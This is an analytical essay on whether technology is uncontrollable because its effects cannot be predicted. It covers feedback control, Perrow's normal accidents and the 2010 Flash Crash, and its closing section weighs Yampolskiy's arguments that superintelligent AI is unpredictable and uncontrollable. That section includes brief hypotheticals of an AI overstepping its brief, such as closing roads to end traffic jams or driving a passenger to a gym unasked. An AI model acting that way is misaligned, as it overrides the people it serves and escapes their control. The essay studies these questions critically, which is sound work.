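# Whether technical systems are uncontrollable because their effects cannot be predicted across contexts

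## The argument, and what prediction and control mean

Philosophers and sociologists of technology have long disputed whether people can control the technical systems they make, and researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently joined the dispute. People can easily copy a computer program and run it almost anywhere, so it ends up in many settings, and nobody can predict what effects all the copies together will have. Some writers conclude that such a system is beyond control, whatever its makers or regulators do. The information-systems scholars Demetis and Lee hold a sociological version of this view, and several AI theorists hold a formal one that draws on logic and physics. Their opponents answer that engineers routinely control things they cannot predict, or that the real obstacle to control is a system with goals of its own.

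The worry predates computers, but *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival meanings of "controlling" technology, traces its modern form to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Computers changed the worry because fairly exact mathematics described the behaviour of older machines, while there is always a gap between what a program's author specified and what the program does when it runs.

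### The five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Copies of an artefact are alike.
2. The contexts that the copies enter differ from one another, and they interact.
3. So nobody can foresee the total effects of the copies.
4. What nobody can foresee, nobody can control. (This is the disputed step.)
5. So systems of this kind are inherently uncontrollable.

A context consists of a copy's users, its inputs, the systems connected to it and the rules that apply where it operates. Every copy of one version of a spreadsheet program contains the same instructions, so testing one copy in a sense tests them all. But the copy in a hospital pharmacy and the copy in a bank receive different figures from different people, and one office's output becomes another office's input. The copies and their users form a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour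 is hard to derive from the parts. Step three is a claim about that joint behaviour.

A critic can grant the first three steps, at least for the sake of argument. The argument then depends on step four, which moves from what people can know to what they can do. Step four is logically equivalent to the claim that whatever somebody controls, somebody can foresee. This is easily confused with its converse, that whatever people can foresee they can control. In *What to do next?*, a paper on business strategy, Wiltbank, Dew and colleagues (2006) identify the converse as the presumption that makes prediction so central to planning, and argue that prediction and control are independent. If they are independent, both claims are false, but each claim needs its own counterexample, and only a case of control without foresight would refute step four.

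### Prediction

Prediction is saying in advance, within a stated margin, what a system will do or cause. Whether a statement counts as a prediction can depend on that margin. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) accepts a statement as an earthquake prediction only if it gives the date and time, the location and the magnitude, and by that standard no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. USGS does calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a given number of years. It also rules out earthquakes of magnitude 10 or more, because no known fault is long enough to produce one. *Scenario Planning*, a conservation paper by Peterson, Cumming and Carpenter (2003), uses a looser standard that counts a probability distribution for specified variables at a specified time as a prediction.

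So the same fault can be unpredictable by one standard and partly predictable by another, which makes step three ambiguous too. Nobody could list everything that ten million copies of a program will cause next year, but it may still be possible to put limits on those effects.

Peterson and colleagues add that people who take a prediction seriously change what they do, which makes accurate forecasts hard wherever people are involved. This supports step three but counts slightly against step four, because people who make a warning false by heeding it seem to have exercised a small amount of control.

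### Control

Control is the ability of one system to bring another into a chosen set of states and keep it there. The computer scientists Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define it in nearly the same way. They say that system A controls system B when A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of the state space, which is the set of all conditions the world could be in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted by Gentry (2020) in *Extended Control Systems*, gives a stricter definition, in which A must be able to drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A motorist whose brakes work but whose steering has failed can still stop the car, and to that extent has control, but has lost most of it in Dennett's sense.

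Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that writers on loss of control rarely first establish what there is to lose. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably, or the "setting and getting of goals" for short. A goal is a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states, so the "getting" half comes close to Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues add the "setting" half and the explicit restrictions on goals. Under their definition, nobody controls the sunrise, even if humanity wants it every morning, because it would happen without anyone's help. Someone who wins an honest lottery is not in control of winning either, because the method would not work reliably.

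A larger difference is in what is being controlled. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as a relation between two systems. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave out the second system and ask whether a person or group can still choose goals and reach them. The same facts can therefore count as control under one definition and not the other. A country might be unable to steer a foreign software product and still feed its people reliably. Officials might have a working off switch for a program but rely on its advice so heavily that they no longer set their own goals. The relational definition is better for testing step four, because step five is a conclusion about systems, while the goal-based definition is more useful for studying effects on society. The weakness of the goal-based definition, which Chin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on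 the context and on whoever sets the goal, so two observers could agree on every fact and still disagree about who is in control.

Either definition leaves room for control of different strengths, depending on how demanding the chosen set of states is:

- Exact steering fixes the precise outcome.
- Bounding keeps outcomes within limits.
- Withdrawal stops or removes the system.

Chin and colleagues' example of a delivery company shows all of these. The company does not steer its lorries exactly, since the drivers decide how to drive, but it bounds them with routes, schedules and bonuses. It could also call a lorry back to the depot. Some people who deny that a system can be controlled are denying only that it can be steered exactly. Watson and Brezovec, two writers in the tradition of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system and never command it.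 Instead of control, they recommend observing how the system operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply, fairly, that this is very close to what they themselves mean by control.

The drivers also have agency, the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions based on what they observe. Chin and colleagues call anything that can set goals an "entity". They include corporations, as well as AI systems whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and don't require either to be conscious. Both the controller and the thing it tries to control can therefore have agency.

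The difference between an uncontrolled system, which nobody is controlling, and an uncontrollable one, which nobody could control, also matters for step five. A lorry rolling downhill because its handbrake has slipped is uncontrolled but not uncontrollable, since a driver in the cab could stop it. Because control is an ability, a single episode seldom settles whether someone has it. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd, whose account Gentry adopts, measures control by how closely behaviour matches the goal across a large and well-chosen range of possible circumstances, so a lucky success or an isolated failure counts for little.

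### One device, all the copies, and society

Step three is about effects and step five is about systems, a change that is easy to miss. At least three things could be controlled or uncontrolled: a single device, all the deployed copies, and the effects on society. An argument about one of them does not automatically apply to the others.

Control of a whole does not require control of each part. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd with a dog, who moves the flock without directing each sheep at every moment. People can also control the parts while nobody controls the whole, as motorists do in a traffic jam. One AI case that Chin and colleagues list is the flood of fake submissions to research journals. Each copy of the text generator may have done exactly what its user asked, but the flood still weakens editors' ability to screen papers. This can happen without any AI system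 gaining control of anything.

Knowing a lot about how a device came to be is not enough to know its effects either. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* reports an objection by Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, that some scholars study who designed a technology and why but pay too little attention to its material consequences. The essay questions why knowing about the designers and their motives should entail knowing the consequences.

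Switching off one laptop takes a second, but switching off every copy of a program requires a channel to every machine that runs it, and the effects on society may outlast the last copy. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome, for a given system, as a state from which it cannot return to the states it desires. Withdrawing a device does not reverse such an outcome once it has occurred. Sometimes, though, the effects do stop with the cause. USGS reports that earthquakes linked to wastewater disposal in deep wells in Colorado, Ohio and Arkansas ceased after operators halted the injection, which did not require predicting the next tremor.

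### Where prediction and control come apart

If step four were true, people could control only what they can predict. The table sorts four familiar things by whether people can predict them and whether people can control them.

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | A lift | A solar eclipse |
| **Not predicted** | A heated room in changeable weather (nobody predicts the heating it will need) | An earthquake |

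A passenger who presses the lift button for the fourth floor both controls and predicts where the lift will go. Eclipses are a clear case of prediction without control, because people can forecast them but cannot move the Moon. Edmond Halley published a map of the Moon's shadow over England before the eclipse of 22 April 1715, and astronomers now know the motions of the solar system's bodies centuries ahead, according to Quanta Magazine's *How the Ancient Art of Eclipse Prediction Became an Exact Science* (2024). Before the American eclipse of August 2017, an interviewee told New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) that he could predict the Sun's disappearance at his viewing site to the nearest tenth of a second. Eclipses therefore refute the planners' presumption that foresight brings control, but they do not affect step four.

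The heated room counts against step four. Suppose the goal is the one Chin and colleagues use, a temperature within 2°C of 20°C, and the thermostat switches the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C to leave some slack. On a cold evening the room cools to 19°C, and the heater runs until the sensor reads 21°C. If somebody then opens a window, the room cools faster and the heater comes on more often. The cold evening and the open window are disturbances, outside influences that the controller does not set. The thermostat corrects for them by feedback, which means measuring what a system is doing and using the measurement to adjust it. This works without a weather forecast or a list of who will open which window, even though the amount of fuel the heater will burn that night remains unpredictable.

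Camera autofocus works on a similar principle. In Gentry's example, a photographer at a 100-metre race only points and shoots, while the camera continually adjusts the lens to keep the runners in focus.

The thermostat still needs a heater strong enough for a blizzard and a sensor that takes readings often enough. Chin and colleagues remark that a thermostat measuring the room once a year would be unlikely to achieve its goal. Whoever installs the thermostat must also know that running the heater warms the room. This is a modest prediction, an "if this, then that" statement, which Peterson and colleagues call a projection. The mathematics of feedback defines such conditions exactly.

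A defender of step four can reasonably reply that control requires a model. *Limits to Control*, a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, holds that anyone who wants to engineer control of fully autonomous AI must detect, model and simulate its effects in order to correct them. A theorem by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby lends support by linking good regulation to having a model of the thing regulated. Brcic and Yampolskiy note, however, that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal. How much of a model is needed therefore depends on the system and on how strong the control has to be. The thermostat needs very little because it only has to keep the temperature within bounds. It reacts after the room has drifted, so it could never hold the room at exactly 20°C. Step four is most plausible when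 control means exact steering.

The word "foresee" is also ambiguous. Because of the thermostat, the owner of the heated room can say in October that it will be between 18°C and 22°C on any given night in January. If step four means that control requires foreseeing the disturbances, the heated room is a counterexample. If it means that control requires foreseeing the outcome once the controller is at work, step four is close to true by definition, but step three then has to show that the outcome would stay unforeseeable under every controller that anyone could apply. Pointing to the variety of contexts does not show that, because it describes only the disturbances.

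Natural earthquakes fill the last cell of the table, because people can neither predict nor prevent them. But people can limit the damage to some extent by building safer structures, and USGS puts its effort into this kind of mitigation rather than short-term prediction. So the classification depends on whether the thing to be controlled is the slip of the fault or the damage it causes.

### What "inherently" adds

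Step five claims more than that people have so far failed to control such systems. A system is uncontrolled with respect to a chosen set of states *T* if no controller now at work brings it into *T* and keeps it there. It is uncontrollable with respect to *T* if no controller in *K*, the set of all possible controllers, would do so. "Inherently" makes *K* as wide as possible, so that it includes controllers that nobody has yet built or could afford. *Limits to Control* defines a fundamental limit as an absolute one that lies in the physics or information signalling of the system itself, which excludes merely practical impediments.

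A record of failures samples only a few members of *K*. It can make a pessimist's case more probable, particularly if capable people have tried many different methods, but it cannot cover the methods nobody has tried. Chin and colleagues observe that sending a person to the Moon was not a plausibly attainable goal for most of human history, but had become one by the middle of the twentieth century. While past failures cannot prove the claim, a single controller that works reliably refutes it for that controller's own *T*, though not for a more demanding one.

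Establishing the claim would require an impossibility theorem, which in Brcic and Yampolskiy's words shows that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". The result therefore depends heavily on how the problem is described. Their survey lists the uncontrollability of AI as a result that its proponent has shown without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". It classes that result under the limits of deduction and the unpredictability of superhuman AI under the limits of induction, so it does not present uncontrollability as a mere corollary of unpredictability. They conclude that the deductive results as a whole rule out 100% guarantees of security. Chin and colleagues, who think control is often achievable, agree that nobody ever has absolute control. If the lack of a guarantee were enough to make a system uncontrollable, the heated room would be uncontrollable too,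 because boilers break down.

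## The view that technology is controllable in the small but not in the large

The sociological version of the argument grants that engineers control individual devices but denies that this control survives once many devices interact. Demetis and Lee (2018) put the position most directly in *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, and Roman Yampolskiy, one of the AI theorists on the formal side, quotes them at length. In the 2017 conference version, Demetis and Lee hold that designers can control technology at a "micro-scale", where an artefact's design is strictly linked to its behaviour. At a "macro-scale", they say, interacting technologies produce emergent, non-linear phenomena that "render human controllability irrelevant". An effect is emergent when it belongs to the whole and to none of the parts, and non-linear when its size is out of proportion to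 its cause.

The title refers to their conclusion that people once used computers as tools, but a system of connected technology now uses people, mostly to supply inputs. They point out that almost 90% of people who search the web never look past the first ten results, so searchers mostly choose from what an algorithm has already selected.

Their neatest example is a biology textbook that reached a price of $23,698,655.93 on Amazon because two sellers' programs each based their price on the other's. Ten days passed before anyone noticed and corrected it. To use invented numbers, suppose seller A's program always sets its price 30% above seller B's, and B's program always sets its price 1% below A's. Each round of repricing then multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287, and a $50 book passes $20 million on the fifty-second round. A programmer who knew both rules could have quickly predicted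 this, but one who knew only a single rule could not, because the growth depends on the product of the two multipliers.

So far this supports Demetis and Lee. But either seller could have prevented the absurd price, without knowing the other's rule, by adding an instruction never to ask more than $500. If B added it, A's price could not go above $650. The sellers did not foresee the absurd price, and for ten days they did not control it, but they could have had some control without any more foresight.

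### What the view takes from Luhmann

Luhmann's systems theory starts by distinguishing a system from its environment, which is everything outside the system's boundary. Demetis and Lee draw the boundary around technology. When trading programs mostly respond to each other, they form the system, and the traders are in its environment, where they supply settings and react to results.

They also use Luhmann's definition of complexity as a measure of how far a system falls short of relating each of its elements to every other. It must fall short because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of elements. Among *n* elements there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten programs and more than 40 million for 9,000. No program can respond to all the others, so each accepts a few signals and rejects the rest according to rules its programmer wrote in advance. Its response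 becomes a signal for other programs, and the effects may come back to it as a new input. Such a loop can cancel a deviation, as in a thermostat, or enlarge one, as it did between the two booksellers.

Demetis, in *Technology as an Observing System*, describes such effects as "discernible but non-causal", by which he means that nobody can attribute them to specific causes. The term is unfortunate because an effect with a thousand causes is still caused, and someone who cannot say which cause mattered most may still be able to act on several of them. The wording matters because Demetis and Lee go on to conclude that technology in this condition "cannot be controlled in a causal way".

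Demetis and Lee's own example shows the difficulty. Company A wants to sell a stock, and its program starts by asking $20 and will go down to $10. Company B's program starts by offering $6 and will go up to $12. The two can only trade between $10 and $12, so most of each company's planned range is useless, and neither designer could have known this beforehand. Demetis and Lee argue that the designers' intentions matter less and less when there are millions of trades and the price limits themselves change with the market. That may well be true of the price at which the companies trade, but A never sells below $10 and B never pays more than $12, whatever the other does. Each designer can still limit the price, though not set it exactly. The limit is weaker if the program takes it from the market, as in their more realistic case, but a designer chose to let the program do so.

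### How engineers close a domain off, and how connection opens it

Luhmann also had an account of how technological control works when it succeeds. Kallinikos (2005), in *The order of technology*, develops it into a theory of what computer networks have changed. Engineers mark off a domain and rebuild its complexity as a small set of causal relations, which Kallinikos calls functional simplification. They then achieve functional closure by putting what he calls a "protective cocoon" around those relations to keep out interference. A motorway has both features. It keeps out pedestrians and crossing traffic, and the remaining traffic is simple enough for huge numbers of cars to travel at high speed.

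In software, the simplification consists of breaking a task into fixed steps. A purchasing program, for instance, takes the user from comparing prices to placing the order, receiving the invoice and paying. The cocoon consists of passwords, encryption and rules about which inputs the program accepts. Kallinikos wrote in 2005 that learning algorithms change little about this, because the learning procedure is itself a fixed algorithm. That part of his account has held up worst, because a fixed learning procedure can produce a program whose steps nobody laid out.

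Because a closed domain is simple and protected, engineers can greatly magnify the forces inside it, so a breach does more damage than it would elsewhere. A breakdown on a country lane delays a few people, while one on a motorway can cause a queue several miles long. A closed sequence of operations also cannot adapt when something unexpected gets in. Engineers therefore add safety devices, but they can design these only around incidents they can imagine, so the devices are simplified and closed too. If a safety device fails, something else has to catch the failure. Kallinikos compares the resulting layers to scaffolding, which often collapses all at once, and cites a server for monitoring traffic at Heathrow airport that failed for a few hours in 2004. Luhmann made the same point by rewriting a line of the poet Hölderlin to say that where there is control, risk grows as well.

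Kallinikos, though, sees connection as a greater threat to control than these layers. He describes control as "an exercise in boundary drawing and boundary management", and the internet's purpose is to cross boundaries. Rail and air traffic systems rest on such different principles that nobody could merge them, so one takes over where the other stops. But with enough work, programmers can make almost any two pieces of software exchange data. A local failure can then spread, and the old remedy of isolating it becomes harder.

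This account is more useful for testing step four than talk of emergence is, because it identifies something that would have to be missing for control to fail. But Kallinikos says only that isolation may no longer be easy, not that the boundaries have gone for good. He calls it perhaps naive to imagine the internet as a single smooth platform, since firewalls and incompatible systems divide it. A hospital can disconnect its network during a computer virus outbreak, but it may not be able to go on treating patients. Demetis and Lee rightly observe that many fields no longer have any manual fallback. Connection can therefore make isolation so disruptive that nobody resorts to it. That is a serious practical problem, but isolation is still available to the controller.

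### One artefact, different results

The historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg made a related point without using systems theory. The first of his "laws", set out in a 1986 essay, is that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He argued that the same technology can have quite different results in different contexts. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT, which became notorious in industrial countries for harming wildlife but saved many lives in India, where health workers used it against malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

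DDT is the same chemical everywhere and involves no algorithm. Its results differed entirely because of where and how people used it, so the example supports the second step of the argument and makes the third more plausible, but it does not support the fourth. Governments responded with rules that vary by context. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, while the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, still permits its use against disease-carrying insects. Regulators could restrict the chemical without foreseeing every effect on every species. However, they acted late, after the damage had appeared, and residues stay in the soil long after spraying stops.

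An older and bolder claim underlies the work of all these writers. In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote that "technique", his word for all efficient methods as well as machines, had become autonomous and now obeyed its own laws. Langdon Winner traced the history of this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and took seriously the worry that people adapt their ends to the means available. The article *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* defines autonomy as the ability of a selectively closed system to determine itself, so a technology can be autonomous without having a will.

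Critics have objected that the idea excuses people who could act. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained in 1976 that even highly placed managers presented themselves as innocent victims of a technology for which they took no responsibility. This offers another explanation of what Ellul saw, though it doesn't refute him. If the people in charge believe that nobody could control a system, they may stop trying, and an observer will then wrongly conclude that it can't be controlled.

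### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the most detailed version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). As Kallinikos summarises him, accidents are unavoidable in tightly interconnected systems whose parts affect one another in non-linear and therefore hardly predictable ways. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even when they are rare, because they result from the way the system is built.

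Perrow's theory rests on two properties. Interactive complexity means failures in separate parts can combine in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means each event follows quickly from the last, with little slack to intervene. A university is complex, but its departments are loosely coupled, so a problem in one seldom disrupts another. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a simple, visible order. His prediction applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear power station.

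His leading case was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to prevent excessive pressure, as it should, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply as a precaution, and part of the core melted.

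Perrow concluded that added safeguards can create new ways to fail, and Luhmann made the same point in his line about control and risk. Suppose an accident has a small probability *p* each year, and a new safeguard prevents a fraction *c* of such accidents but causes an accident itself with probability *q*. The yearly risk becomes about *p*(1 − *c*) + *q*, which is lower than before only if *q* is less than *cp*. With the invented values *p* = 1%, *c* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2%, the safeguard reduces the risk from 1% to 0.3%. A second safeguard of the same quality reduces it to 0.23%, and a third to 0.223%. However many the engineers add, the risk never falls below *q*/*c*, or about 0.222%, though that is still a reduction of more than three-quarters. If the plant had started with a risk below 0.222%, each new safeguard would have made it more dangerous. Luhmann's line is true of some systems,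 mainly those that are already quite safe or whose safeguards are crude, but it isn't a general law.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous, tightly coupled systems but rarely have a serious accident. They spent time with air traffic controllers and with the crews of aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The methods these "high-reliability" organisations use don't depend on foreseeing which parts will fail together. They train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, and encourage staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, whoever is closest to the problem takes charge, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor can halt landings.

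The obvious weakness of the reply is that the researchers picked organisations with good records. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found a history of alarming near misses in the American nuclear arsenal, which outsiders had thought very reliable. Much of the disagreement is also about scale, and the Berkeley researchers can be right that a particular plant is reliable even if Perrow is right to expect accidents across the industry. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has a 99.5% chance of getting through a five-year study without one, so it will look like proof of high reliability. But 400 such plants, if independent, would have roughly a one in three chance of at least one accident every year.

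Perrow did not conclude that complex technology is beyond control. He sorted technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and by what it would cost to do without them. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some marine transport and genetic research, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and aviation. He would have had no reason to sort them if he had thought them all equally uncontrollable, and abandoning a technology, as he advised for nuclear power, is one way for a society to control it.

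### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Demetis and Lee take their main evidence from the American stock market, where trading programs interact thousands of times a second. On 6 May 2010, investors were already nervous about a possible default by the Greek government. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5%, and an index of expected volatility had risen by 22.5%. Buyers were withdrawing, and the volume of standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had dropped by 55%.

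The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official reconstruction of what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At about 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect an existing investment in shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, each minute the program was to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

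If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next. This is a sensible way to hide a large sale when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold almost nothing for long, bought many of the contracts at first. At about 2:44 they began reselling them aggressively, often to one another. Every resale counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. Meanwhile, other traders saw that the futures had become cheap compared with the underlying shares, so they bought E-Minis and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

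In the worst seconds of the crash, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the index lost another 1.7% in those seconds, and offers to buy futures shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The Dow fell by as much as 998.5 points, or about 9%. *The systemic role of technology in the creation of financial instability*, a book chapter on the crash, puts the market value lost within minutes at $1 trillion.

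Then the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to testimony by CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had fallen by 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. That set off an automatic rule called Stop Logic, which halted trading at 2:45:28 so that buyers could come back. When trading resumed, the gap was a quarter of a point again, and the price climbed by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%. In a presentation that same month, CFTC and SEC (2010) staff also dated the rebound from the pause.

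This is a single episode, and prices might have recovered without the pause once they were low enough to attract bargain hunters. But the price rose even though the fund was still selling. When trading resumed, its program had about 40,000 contracts left to sell, more than it had sold during the fall. Since the selling that triggered the fall had not stopped, the pause probably explains a good part of the recovery.

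The pause was much less effective for the stock market. Shares kept falling for a minute or two after the futures had turned, and some briefly traded for a cent before the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The New York Stock Exchange had its own pauses for individual shares, and several had taken effect by about 1 p.m. They did not prevent the crash, partly because the same shares continued to trade on other exchanges. The E-Mini traded on only one exchange, which could stop all trading in it at once.

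### Losing the cause and losing control

Demetis and Lee are right that the crash had no single cause. They emphasise that five months of investigation found none, and no faulty program that anybody could repair. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, agreed in *Crash Cart*, his comment on the final report, that there was "no one culprit", although he also described the sale of the 75,000 contracts as the moment when the markets went into shock. In 2015 American prosecutors added to the list of causes when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

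However, the five-second pause did not depend on finding a cause. The exchange's rule measured how far and how fast the price was moving, and it would have had the same effect if the seller had been a bank, a hacker or a clerk who mistyped an order. A household fuse likewise cuts the current without identifying the faulty appliance. People usually need to trace the cause to repair a system or decide who should pay for the damage, but they can often stop the system or keep it within limits without doing so.

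Demetis and Lee interpret the pause differently. They take it to show how far control of technology now depends on more technology, and how little is left for people to do except adjust the programs and restart them. The description is accurate, but the definition of control does not require the controller to act by hand. People at the exchange decided beforehand what sort of price movement should stop the market. A person at the keyboard would have been too slow to make that decision at the time. Demetis and Lee put the average human reaction time for clicking a button at 215 milliseconds, and nearly half of that last drop in price would have been over by then.

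Luhmann and Kallinikos raise a better objection, that designers can only build safeguards against what they have imagined. But prices moving too fast is a very large class of events, and designers could guard against it without imagining this particular one. Regulators then applied the same reasoning. Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, asked for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading in any security with excessive volatility, and a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares began in June 2010. The futures exchange still uses automatic pauses, which typically last between two and ten seconds, according to Topstep, a company that trains futures traders. Each of these is one more safeguard with its own value of *q*. One might fail, for example, if terrorists or hackers disabled a stop algorithm to cause a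 crash, as Demetis and Lee suggest they could.

The pause also depended on conditions that many systems don't meet. The exchange had a fast and reliable measurement to act on, and all the trading in the contract passed through its computers. Perhaps most important, a futures market can stop trading for five seconds without hurting anyone. Three Mile Island lacked this last condition. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, but radioactive decay kept heating the core for hours, and that heat did the damage. Once farmers had sprayed DDT, nobody could halt it from a central point. An argument that some technology is uncontrollable in the large would be much stronger if it showed that such conditions were missing and that nobody could supply them, which doesn't follow from complexity alone.

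Algorithms did not cause the loss of control over the whole market either. In the crash of 1987, which Demetis and Lee also mention, the American market fell by 22.61%, and some brokers stopped answering their telephones to avoid taking sell orders. Computerised selling played a part in that crash too, but people still handled most orders, and nobody controlled prices. If a market is uncontrollable because no participant determines its prices, then markets have always been uncontrollable, and trading programs have only made them faster.

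Demetis and Lee have a stronger case if "control" means, as it does for Chin and colleagues, setting goals as well as achieving them. People who choose among ten search results, or restart trading programs whose combined behaviour they don't understand, may gradually stop deciding what they want. A working off switch doesn't answer this claim, which is about dependence, but the claim doesn't follow from unpredictability. In *The technological construction of reality*, Demetis and Angell (2024) extend this line of thought to AI and treat an undetermined world as one that leaves people free to choose what to build and responsible for the result. That is hard to reconcile with the picture of humans as tools of the system.

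Whether the Flash Crash counts as a failure of control depends on *T*, the set of states that the controller is meant to maintain. If *T* is a market without sudden falls, the rules in force that day failed, and the crash does not show whether better ones would have succeeded. If *T* is only a futures market that does not keep falling once the buyers have gone, a simple automatic rule seems to have been enough, even though the people who wrote it did not know what would trigger it.

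## The view that logic and physics rule out control of general learning systems

An episode such as the Flash Crash tests only the controllers in place at the time, but several AI theorists want a proof that covers every possible controller. They write about machines that learn and act across many fields, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

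### Predicting a more capable system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

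The proof rules out only predicting all of a system's actions. Someone who correctly guesses nine out of ten of a grandmaster's moves can still lose every game, so a good deal of partial prediction remains possible. Yampolskiy accepts that, and also that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know what move it would play on any given turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. They were much weaker players than Kasparov, so a program whose every move they could predict would not have beaten him.

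Yampolskiy thinks the unpredictable steps still matter, because there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state and most of them are unsafe. This problem doesn't show in chess, where no legal move hurts anybody. An AI system asked to end a city's traffic jams has no rules limiting it to harmless actions, and it could end the jams by closing the roads.

He concludes that 100% safe AI is impossible but that people can make AI safer, because they can predict some things about the systems they design. This is much more modest than step five. If nobody can foresee each action, nobody can guarantee safety by approving each action in advance. But a guarantee can also come from limits on what the system can do. Deep Blue's opponents, for example, knew it would not move a rook diagonally even though they could not foresee its next move.

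### Arguing from the worst case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity could "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He studies the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he reasons that a solution to it would also handle simpler cases. He leaves those cases to future work.

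That is correct, but the inference doesn't work in reverse. A bridge that can carry a tank can also carry a bicycle, but if nobody can build a bridge for tanks, it may still be possible to build one for bicycles. If Yampolskiy's argument succeeds, it shows that one kind of system is uncontrollable, but it leaves open whether people can control systems that are simpler than that kind and more complex than a program that plays noughts and crosses.

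Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the passenger tells the car to stop and it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by stopping at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car drives to a gym because it calculates that a workout would be good for the passenger. Yampolskiy argues that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both", because people lose safety at the explicit end of this range and control at the delegated end.

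To prove that explicit control can never be complete, he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!", which it violates whether it obeys or disobeys. The paradox is genuine, but it has little bearing on control in the sense of bringing a system into a chosen set of states. The order requires exactly those states in which the AI does not do what the order requires. No set can contain exactly the states it does not contain, so whoever gives the order has not chosen a set of states, and the AI's failure to obey does not show that they have lost control of it.

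The trade-off between safety and control is a more serious problem. But Yampolskiy describes an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and says that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. This is a form of bounding, though he does not think it is enough for superintelligence, because where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". The impossibility therefore comes largely from his choice of *T*, which excludes even a tiny risk. Extinction is a good reason for a strict standard, but nobody can reduce the risk of extinction from an asteroid to zero either.

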